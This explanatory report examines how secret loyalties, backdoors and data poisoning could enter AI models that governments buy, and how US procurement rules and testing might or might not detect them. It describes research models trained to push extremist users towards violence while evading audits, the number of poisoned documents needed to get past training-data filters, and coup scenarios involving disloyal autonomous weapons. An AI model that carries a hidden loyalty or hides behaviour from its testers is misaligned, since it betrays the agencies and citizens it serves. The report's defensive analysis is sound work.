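# Assurance against implanted allegiances in AI bought by governments

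## How could a government end up buying an AI that serves someone else?

An implanted allegiance is a hidden disposition that someone puts into an AI model so that it serves a party other than its rightful user. That party, called the model's principal, could be a foreign state, a company executive, a politician or anyone else able to tamper with the model. Governments use large language models, which learn to produce text and computer code from enormous collections of examples. They mostly buy these models from private companies and do not observe how they are developed.

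Software buyers have long worried about hidden ways into programs, but an expert can at least read the instructions in an ordinary program. A language model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and nobody can tell from these numbers what the model will do in every situation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), note that security tools can flag a changed line of code, whereas poisoned training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished system.

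### How a developer makes a model, and where an allegiance could enter

A developer first collects data, typically trillions of words and word fragments from web pages, public code and other sources, and filters out what it does not want. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts this material well. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without any access to the developer, by putting text where the developer is likely to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. The method is unreliable because an outsider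 cannot control whether the text survives the filters or has the intended effect.

In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into a usable assistant by training it further on smaller sets of example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Most of this data is private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, although some of it, such as ratings from ordinary users, comes from outside. An insider can also study the filters and prepare material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than the public data, which the companies already know is under attack. Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, so a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to a successor.

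Once training ends, the weights are a set of files, and someone with the right permissions could replace the approved files with a poisoned version. The operator then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. Someone who can edit the prompt could, without retraining the model, add an instruction to favour someone or the trigger for a hidden behaviour already in the weights.

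The last stage is serving, in which computers run the model and send its answers to users, often through further filters. A customer who sees only the answers may not be able to tell which layer shaped them. For example, a research project called SpeechMap tested the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba in May 2025 and found broad censorship in the versions that anyone can download. It also recorded many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max service, which it attributed to a second layer of censorship outside the model, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

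### Ideological bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne sort the possible results by sophistication. The simplest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. They worry about it least, because a bias that appears everywhere is easy to find by asking the model questions. Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a modified Qwen model, asked the original model 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and another language model graded 98 of the answers as censored. Such a slant need not be secret. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 openly forbid AI services for the public in mainland China from generating certain political content. It is harder to agree on what neutral would look like, and a government that grades models for bias will soon face disputes over its grades.

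A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger could be a phrase, or a sign that the model is working on a US government codebase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a tester who does not know it can easily miss the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors many times.

A model with a full secret loyalty works out for itself, across many situations, how to advance its principal's interests and avoid discovery, without relying on a single trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but thought that models might acquire them in the near future. They regard this kind of loyalty as the most severe long-term threat.

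In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three small Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, a loyalty to one particular politician. The models were meant to encourage a user towards violence or sabotage if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. They did so in about 70% of new test conversations that met this condition, in at most 2.5% of those that did not, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On everyday requests they were almost indistinguishable from the original models. Auditors who could only question the models, and did not know which politician they favoured, did not find the loyalty. An ordinary backdoor in the same set-up worked almost perfectly after much less training, which suggests that a loyalty is harder to instil.

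Lamerton and Roger controlled the post-training and chose in advance when and how the model would help, so their result does not establish that anyone can build a model that decides this for itself. They describe backdoors and secret loyalties as two ends of a spectrum, on which a behaviour is closer to a loyalty when a wider range of circumstances triggers it, but their experiments did not test this idea. Banerjee and Aarne add that the difference may depend mostly on the model's ability. The same poisoned data that produces a crude bias in a weak model might produce something closer to scheming in a strong one. If they are right, a buyer has reason to want control over the training process before the worst case becomes possible.

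### Who could do it

What an implanter can do depends on where they stand, and so does the value of any paperwork the government receives.

| Implanter | What they can reach | Whose records they could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who poisons public data | Public text and code that the developer may collect | Nobody's inside the company; an honest record would simply list the poisoned page as a source |
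| A lone engineer | The data, code, weights or system prompt that their permissions cover | Their own entries, such as the description of a dataset or a code change, but not logs that others control |
| The developer's leadership | Every stage, and the staff who check each stage | All of the company's records, including test reports and statements to the government |
| An official of the buying government | The specification, the government's own system prompt and extra training, and the acceptance tests | The government's records; the vendor's only with the vendor's help |

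A foreign state can occupy more than one of these positions. It can poison public data from outside, and it can recruit an engineer or steal an engineer's password. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives break into a company to learn how its filters work, then flood public code repositories with material that passes them.

The sources disagree about who poses the greatest threat. Banerjee and Aarne put nation-states first because they have the money, the motive and a record of sabotage, though the risk of exposure and retaliation holds them back. They consider insiders a moderately likely threat, partly because an employee faces prosecution. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider executives at the leading AI companies the greatest danger for secret loyalties in particular.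 *AI-Enabled Coups* addresses a more distant and more extreme event, a seizure of power with AI that surpasses the best human experts. Both reports agree that executives are hard to stop because they can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

Buyers' main protection against a disloyal leadership at an AI company has been the number of people that leadership would need. Forethought judged in April 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would take so much technical work that someone would notice. It expected that protection to fade once AI systems did the work, because a chief executive could then give the order without telling another person. The work has been shifting to AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who reported that AI wrote all of his code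 contributions in December 2025.

The person seeking the AI's loyalty could also be an official of the government buying it, though the government is usually seen as the victim. A head of state or a general may be legally entitled to command a military system, and could use that authority to press for one that obeys them personally. A vendor's honest records give little protection if the same official commissions the model and approves its tests, which is one argument for an evaluator outside the executive.

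### Why government use raises the stakes

Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Unlike a human spy, who works in one office, a compromised model has the same allegiance in every office that uses it.

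Computer code is a good civilian example, because an agency may run a program for years after a model wrote it. *What's in America's Code?*, published by the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton in May 2026, compared four Chinese models and one American model on programming tasks, with and without a mention that the code was for the US government. The mention raised the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 130%. Two of the other Chinese models worsened by 20% and 5%, the fourth did not change, and the American model improved by 18%. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reported a smaller gap for a version of Qwen3-Coder. Attackers could exploit 70% of the web applications it wrote for a US defence contractor, against 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one.

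Neither test shows that anybody planted the difference, and both companies acknowledge this. Both also have a commercial interest in the results, since Booz Allen sells this kind of testing and Hirundo, the company behind Luria's article, sells model repair. Hirundo's headline figures come from one model on one task, which showed the clearest gap of the 11 it tried. The anoni.net community had found no outside replication by 1 November. After Hirundo retrained the model to remove its political slant, the main gaps were no longer statistically significant, but a further comparison still showed one between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo interprets that gap as a reaction to the type of organisation rather than the country. The model may have learned all these differences from its training data without anyone intending it. The weak code is equally dangerous to the agency either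 way, but the remedy differs. Testing the code can catch the flaws whether or not anyone planted them, while searching the training records for a culprit might find nobody.

Someone could train an autonomous military drone to work normally until its camera picks up a particular visual marker, and then to hold fire. The drone would pass every trial in which the marker did not appear, and an enemy who knew the marker could paint it on vehicles to protect them. Forethought extends the idea to armed forces in which machines have replaced soldiers. Coups in established democracies have been rare partly because soldiers refuse to take part, and past coups elsewhere have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody intervened. Enough autonomous weapons with a secret loyalty would give coup plotters the force they need without relying on soldiers who might refuse. That scenario requires far more automation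 than any military had when Forethought described it.

### The proposals, and what assurance means

Forethought's authors asked governments to impose safeguards on AI developers "through terms of procurement, regulation, and legislation". They considered contract terms comparatively easy to put in place, whereas laws are hard to pass, and they pointed out that a government cannot alter agreed terms on its own. Their main proposals against secret loyalties, with the additions of Banerjee and Aarne, are these:

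- Independent auditors search the model for hidden objectives, with access to its internals, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code.
- The developer divides the work so that different teams control different stages and several people review all code.
- The developer takes a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) right after training, stores it in several safe places and checks it regularly.
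- A test team tries to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions, to find out whether the defences would stop it.
- The government buys critical systems from several independent providers, so that one disloyal supplier cannot control everything.
- The developer records where its training data came from and every change it made to that data.
- Researchers develop training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly.

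Banerjee and Aarne also want the government to organise attack exercises against AI companies and to publish voluntary security guidance through its standards institute, NIST. Buyers of ordinary software have some older tools, such as contractual attestation (a vendor's signed statement that something about its product is true), escrow (depositing a copy with a third party), and certification by a testing laboratory.

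Safeguards applied at the time of purchase may come too late. Forethought warns that the AI systems a company uses to build its products could already be disloyal long before a military starts to buy, and could help those products pass their tests. Buying from several suppliers does not help much either if they all build on the same company's AI.

A buyer wants these requirements to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim about a system, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can check. Suppose a vendor claims that the model now answering an agency's questions is the one that passed the agency's tests. The evidence could be two hashes of the weights, one from the day of the tests and one from today, and a government technician could compute both on equipment that the vendor does not control. If the hashes match, no engineer has swapped the files since the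 tests. But a match doesn't show what the files contained when they were tested, so it doesn't protect against an outsider who poisoned the model a year earlier or a chief executive who submitted a disloyal model in the first place. A signed statement that the model has no hidden loyalties may give the government someone to sue, but it provides even less assurance because it comes with no evidence for anyone to check.

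## What do US federal rules require AI vendors to show?

Two offices write most of the rules under which US civilian agencies buy AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda that tell agencies how to buy and use it. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, and writes standard clauses for those contracts. A memorandum binds only the agencies, so its requirements don't bind a vendor until an agency puts them into a contract. The Defense Department has its own procurement rules, which Congress adds to every year.

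### The White House memoranda

In October 2024, OMB released memorandum M-24-18, which required agencies to obtain documentation from vendors when buying AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The documentation covered matters such as the system's performance, the vendor's own tests and the data used to develop the model. An agency worried about poisoned data could have used it to start checking. But the requirements applied to invitations to bid issued from 23 March 2025, and the new administration replaced the memorandum on 3 April, so few contracts can have been subject to it.

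Two memoranda replaced it: M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. Under M-25-21, an agency must test any "high-impact" system before deployment and write an assessment of its likely effects. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people, such as whether someone receives a government service. Agencies often have no access to the code, the weights or the training data. In that case, OMB suggests sending queries and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. The second method relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

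M-25-22 is mostly about competition and the government's own data. Agencies must avoid dependence on a single vendor, stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and favour American AI. These terms require vendors to reveal very little about their models.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, restricts agencies to large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Read literally, this forbids a secret loyalty to a politician. But vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications,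 evaluations or similar documents, and the order directs OMB to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. Those documents may not reveal a loyalty trained into the weights, because the engineer responsible would have no reason to change them.

OMB's implementing memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. As a minimum, agencies must obtain:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy;
- a model card, system card or data card, which is a summary in which the developer describes how it made and tested the product;
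- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask about pre-training and post-training, the results of bias evaluations, the controls available to customers, and third-party changes to the model. Questions about post-training cover roughly the stage at which an insider could most easily plant a loyalty. But the vendor supplies the answers, and a vendor unaware of tampering will describe the training it thinks it carried out.

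### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA then tried to turn these principles into contract terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the agency issued a first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026, with an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing set of contracts from which agencies order commercial products.

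That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), limited contractors to American AI systems and barred any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. Contractors had to disclose every AI system they used and answer for companies further up the supply chain. The draft also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, although the vendor did not have to retrain the model. The ban on refusals would have helped an official who wanted an AI that served them personally, since a vendor's usage policy is one of the few obstacles outside the official's control.

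Industry objected, and on 17 June GSA published a revision. Its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August and left open whether a deviation or a formal rule would follow. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA limited the clause to large language models and narrowed the licence to the work described in each contract. GSA also appeared to replace the American-only rule with terms against foreign control. Under these terms, no foreign government could control the model or compel disclosure of government data, and no adversary government could develop, manage or operate the model.

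GSA issued the final text of the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which is a departure from the published procurement regulation for a whole category of contracts. A class deviation lets the agency act at once and leave formal notice and comment for later. K. Sophie Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a report for the news site FedScoop, that the clause is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, could use it immediately for new contracts and could choose to add it to existing ones. It took effect on 19 October 2026.

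GSA introduced the clause through a series of class deviations that *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) set up in January to carry out an order on simplifying procurement. GSA describes the wider project as an effort to minimise policies that neither law nor sound procurement requires, but this clause adds duties for vendors. GSA can withdraw it as quickly as it introduced it.

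### Which purchases and which companies

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems (which carry out tasks with some independence), and document or productivity tools built on a language model. It applies only if the language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The June draft had exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. Vendors found that exemption hard to interpret, and the final clause expressly includes AI-enabled document tools.

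GSA also excluded a contractor's internal use of AI, unless the government receives or uses the tool or the contracting officer decides otherwise. A consultancy therefore doesn't have to report every employee who drafts an email with a chatbot. But the exclusion may also leave out one of the more plausible routes for harm, which is insecure code written with a contractor's AI tools. Booz Allen and Luria both measured security flaws in code that Chinese models wrote for American government clients. A contractor could use such a model on its own computers, deliver only the finished program, and fall outside the clause if no government data went into the model.

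The prime contractor, the company that signs with GSA, is often not the model's developer. It may be a reseller, or an integrator that builds a product around another company's model. A flowdown term is one that the prime contractor must copy into its subcontracts, so that the duty reaches companies that have no contract with the government. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) described the June version as reaching the entire supply chain, from developers to service providers.

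Vendors argued that this could not work. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that the large AI companies sell on standard terms and neither accept a customer's flowdowns nor sign separate attestations for each contract. An integrator cannot see the model's architecture or the origin of its training data, so it cannot certify either. The Coalition, an association of government suppliers, has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but its description is hard to dispute. An integrator's signed statement about training it never observed gives the government no evidence about that training.

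The association proposed that contractors should instead rely on existing certificates, such as independent reports on a company's security controls. Those certificates cover how a company protects its computers and its customers' information, so a disloyal model could run in a data centre that has every one of them. The association also suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those whose terms it had accepted. This suits the problem better, because the government would be questioning the companies that hold the training records.

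As a compromise, GSA's final clause requires the prime contractor to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The contractor can show compliance by passing the terms down to them, collecting their attestations and recording its own checks. It must report a material violation within 72 hours. Subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model must receive the terms, but Wiley notes that the definition of a subcontractor now includes only firms that handle government data. That limit follows a principle Nvidia had urged on GSA, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

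That principle makes sense for privacy, where the danger comes from whoever holds the information, but it works badly for implanted allegiances, because a model's developer is the company most able to plant a loyalty in it. If the developer publishes the weights and another company runs the model on its own servers for an agency, the developer never receives government data and so appears to fall outside the flowdown. However, GSA's terms on foreign control still apply to models whose developers publish only the weights. Prime contractors need not pass those terms down if the developer also publishes the model's code and data.

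### The right to test and the right to suspend

The government may run its own automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on what private buyers could copy from the clause, points out that the government must be able to run these tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users. Otherwise, a vendor could offer a separate copy for testing that behaves differently from the one officials use. The March draft required the contractor to provide tools for such testing, while under the final text the contractor must only make its best efforts to provide them.

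The March draft treated the government's test questions and methods as government data, which the government had no duty to disclose, so that a vendor could not train its model to pass the tests. This precaution is sensible but limited when the government reaches the model over the internet, because the questions still go to computers that the vendor or its supplier controls. Someone there who wanted to protect a hidden behaviour might recognise a long series of automated questions from a government account and have a harmless model answer them.

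These tests would probably catch an obvious political slant. Detecting a narrower loyalty, such as the one Lamerton and Roger trained into their models, depends on the tester guessing the principal. An agency that suspected the right politician, and thought to pose as an extremist who might help that politician, could have exposed that loyalty in a handful of conversations. A standard benchmark for political bias would contain few or no such conversations. The clause at least lets the government choose the questions, so an agency with intelligence about a likely principal could write a test for loyalty to that principal without the vendor's permission.

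GSA also strengthened the government's power to stop using a model. Its June proposal let the government suspend use until the vendor fixed any performance problems, but the final text lets it suspend use at any time. This is valuable when officials suspect a hidden loyalty, because an intelligence report or an odd pattern in the logs may raise suspicion long before anyone can prove a fault. Zava describes another source of such suspicion in the clause. Where a system performs and records the relevant steps, the contractor must supply a summary of its intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved, its choice of model for each request, and any human reviewer's access. The summary might reveal that an agent kept consulting a website unrelated to its task. However, GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", and a model that hid its purpose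 would be unlikely to reveal it there.

An official could misuse broad rights to test and suspend models. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the final wording still left a little room for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though less than the drafts had. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for rights online, objected that nobody knows what counts as ideological content. An official could suspend a model that gave unwelcome answers, call those answers ideological, and reinstate the model after the vendor changed them. Every document on file could be accurate even though the model had moved closer to serving that official.

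### Changes made for other governments

The March draft came close to requiring vendors to disclose whom a model serves. Within 30 days of winning a contract, the vendor would have had to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured the system to comply with a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". This wording was broad enough to include an ordinary industry standard, and GSA narrowed it in June to the statutes, regulations and policies of non-US governments. The vendor would also have had to give 30 days' notice before any later such change, including a change in training.

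In June, GSA asked the public five questions, including whether the clause dealt with changes that could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions without changing the contracting entity". For example, a foreign government might gain control of a developer that supplies a model through an American reseller, then alter the model while the reseller remains the contracting entity.

The disclosure would have worked best for openly imposed changes. A developer that had adapted its model to China's rules on political content would have had to report this, and an agency could then have tested the model for political slant. But a company that sells one model worldwide may also adapt it to European law, and it too would have had to answer yes. If most large vendors answered yes, the agency would have had to ask what changed and why before it could use the answer. A vendor that had obeyed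 a secret request from a foreign intelligence service would have had a strong reason to answer no. Many contractors would not have known the answer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that commercial developers typically do not share this information with the companies that build on their models.

It is unclear whether the final clause kept the duty to report changes made to a model to satisfy foreign law. Will's account of what changed between June and the final text does not mention it. The final clause still has terms on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. The duty would fit among them, but a ban on foreign control can exist without it. This matters to buyers because an American company with American owners could pass a test of control and still have altered its model to satisfy a foreign regulator.

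Both drafts also included a requirement that went beyond foreign states. On request, the contractor had to supply documentation of known biases, including "commercial, political, or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements, or fraudulent/corrupt interests". A chief executive's hidden instruction to favour their own company would fit this description. But the requirement covered only known biases and mostly documents the vendor already had, so the contractor would have had nothing to hand over if the executive had kept the instruction out of the files.

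GSA retreated on political bias more generally, removing most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors now have to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. If the government asks, they must still provide documents and testing methods connected to the principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. The remaining duty concerns the vendor's effort, which a vendor can prove with records of its procedures, however the model behaves.

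### Defence contracts

Congress treated the subject as a security problem. Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover model tampering, attacks through suppliers, model theft, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

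Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the companies that develop or host its AI. The risks it lists include insider threats, data poisoning and tampering. An outsider or a lone engineer would use these routes to plant an allegiance, and listing them gives the Pentagon grounds to ask about them. Congress set 16 June 2026 as the date for a progress report, not for the finished framework.

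Neither section binds a vendor directly. The Pentagon must first turn the framework into contract terms, and Congress told it to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive government information on their own computers. At the lowest level a company assesses itself, and for more sensitive work outside assessors examine its controls. For an AI developer, an extended version could have an assessor check who can edit the training data, whether a colleague must approve each change, and whether staff can alter the logs of their own work.

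An independent assessor's visit would yield better evidence than a vendor's signed statement, but only about the company's procedures at the time of the visit. A developer with excellent controls can still collect a poisoned web page, because the page arrives through the approved route. Its leadership can still order a change and have the proper people approve it. And if an engineer planted a loyalty before the controls took effect, the assessor would find good controls protecting a model that already had that loyalty.

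### Would a secret loyalty change what the vendor produces?

Suppose two vendors sell an agency the same product, except that one vendor's model has a secret loyalty. A rule provides evidence about the loyalty only if it would require the two vendors to hand over different things.

| Rule | What the agency receives | Would the disloyal model's vendor produce anything different? |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-18 (no longer in force) | Documents on performance, testing and training data | Possibly, if the data records were detailed enough to include the poisoned material and somebody looked for it |
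| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Test results, and contract terms on data and competition | Only if a test happened to set off the behaviour |
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | A usage policy, a model card, user guidance and a channel for complaints | No, unless the loyalty was crude enough for users to notice and report |
| GSA clause, documents | Subcontractors' attestations, a record of checks, and papers on request | No, unless someone who knew of the loyalty admitted it |
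| GSA clause, testing and logs | Answers from the live system and summaries of its steps | Yes, if the government asks the right question or the loyalty leaves a trace in the logs |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 | Whatever security evidence the Pentagon writes into its contracts | Probably not, although good controls would make some kinds of tampering harder |

Both vendors would submit the same papers whether a lone engineer planted the loyalty or the chief executive ordered it. The disloyal vendor would be acting in good faith in the first case and lying in the second. The lie could matter in court later, but the agency would need other evidence to discover it.

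The live tests are the exception, because the government itself chooses the questions and sees the answers. The data records that M-24-18 called for might have been another exception if they had identified individual sources in enough detail for an investigator to trace a suspicious answer to the text behind it. A model card that describes the training data as public web pages and licensed text would apply equally to both models.

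## Can records of the training data show that nothing was planted?

A vendor could keep far more detailed records than a model card. Even perfect records could not show that nobody had planted anything, because people can know where a document came from without knowing why somebody wrote it. Records are more useful once the government has a specific suspicion, for example if an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state runs a particular group of websites.

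### What the vendor would keep

Provenance is the record of where data came from, and lineage is the record of every step since. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep both. In practice a developer would need:

- the web address of each document and the time of collection;
- a hash of the content;
- a log of every filter and transformation;
- for synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, the identity of that model;
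- for purchased data, the chain of custody, which names everyone who handled the data before the developer received it.

Suppose a developer collects a page from a programming forum. Its crawler records the address, the time and a hash of the page. A program strips out the menus and saves the remaining text as a new file with its own hash, and a log links the two files. Later a model rewrites the text as a programming exercise, and the log records which model was used. An investigator who found the exercise suspicious could use the log to trace it back to the forum page.

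Training data records can show that nothing was planted only if they are detailed enough. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the options as Google saw them. At one extreme, a company records only the address of a whole dataset. At the other, it builds an index that shows whether a particular example was in the dataset. Google was still weighing the options in between. A single entry for a web crawl may cover billions of pages, so it would not help anyone find a planted one.

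The records also have to be complete, which is hard because engineers can add data to a training run that has already started, and datasets often change without getting a new version number. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to record what a model actually trained on. Developers can build logging into the software that loads the data, search the computers' logs of which files were opened, or run the training in a sandbox that blocks any file missing from a declared list. The sandbox protects best against an insider, but every team has to use it. Google found that such record-keeping is hard to add to existing training systems, so a government that wants these records should ask for them before training begins.

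### Bills of materials and official guidance

Software companies already produce a simpler document of this kind, the software bill of materials. It lists a program's components so that a buyer can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took the view in 2023 that these lists should also cover AI models and their data. Companies usually write them in one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. Both formats have fields for models and datasets.

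The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a list of minimum elements for AI, with ten entries for datasets, including a hash, a licence and the provenance of the data. Provenance covers how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled the data and, for synthetic data, the method that produced it. A developer could probably complete all ten entries for a crawl of billions of pages without naming any of the sites. Whoever fills in the list may also mark the hash of a model as unknown if they have no access to the file. That is a sensible allowance for resellers, but it leaves the buying agency without a hash to check the model file against.

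The working group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and wants companies to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. These scanners compare a program's components with databases of known flaws, but a newly planted document would not be in any database.

In May 2025, agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on training data, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) reports. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the risks the guidance covers as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is a gradual change in the data a system receives. The guidance sets out ten steps, starting with checks on the data's sources. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*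 (2025) encouraged federal agencies and the defence industry to review it.

The G7 list is voluntary too, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points to parallel duties in the EU AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect. A US agency that required such records in its contracts would have to ask for records of individual documents, because a bill of materials can follow the G7 list and describe only whole datasets.

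### How accurate would a filter have to be?

Developers already filter their data, so a vendor might offer its filter logs as evidence that the data is clean. Banerjee and Aarne estimated how good such a filter would have to be.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

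The calculation then runs as follows, where a token is a word or a fragment of one:

1. The 250 documents average about 1,150 tokens each, which makes roughly 287,000 poisoned tokens.
2. A very large model might have 5 trillion parameters. At the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 100 trillion tokens.
3. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, so that one planted document in a thousand gets through. To get 250 documents through, the attacker has to plant 250,000, or about 287 million tokens.
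4. Divided by 100 trillion, that is 0.00029% of the corpus.

With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs only 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%.

Several assumptions favour the attacker. The imagined model is almost 400 times the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues trained, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that size. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments with post-training data, a simple backdoor needed fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty to a politician took about 60,000 conversations. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and a second backdoor they studied weakened when they continued training on clean data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference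 for one company over its rival in small models, and found that most of it disappeared from the larger of these models after they were trained as assistants.

Other assumptions in the calculation favour the defender. One is that the filter never discards clean text. If it removed one clean document in a thousand, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens of good text, about 350 for every token the attacker had planted. A filter strict enough to stop the attack could therefore make the model worse. Another assumption is that each planted document has an independent chance of passing the filter, but an attacker who found one kind of text that passed could write many more like it. Current filters already classify some harmful training data as innocuous.

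The length of the documents matters less. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens rather than 1,150, which raises the total to 420 million tokens but leaves the number of documents at 250,000.

None of these corrections makes the poison easy to see. Even if a loyalty needed a hundred times as much text as the gibberish backdoor, the poison would make up only about 0.03% of the corpus. A vendor could truthfully report that its filter caught 99.9% of known poison and still deliver a compromised model.

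### Looking for poison in a small dataset

Lamerton and Roger tried a different check, in which another AI model reads a sample of the training data. They mixed the conversations that taught their model its loyalty with ordinary user conversations, in three proportions. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They then counted how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

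| Poison in the mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That seems right for a dataset of this size, since someone can read three conversations in a few minutes. The check also did much better than their black-box audits of the finished models. But the numbers are so small that one conversation more or less would change the percentages a lot.

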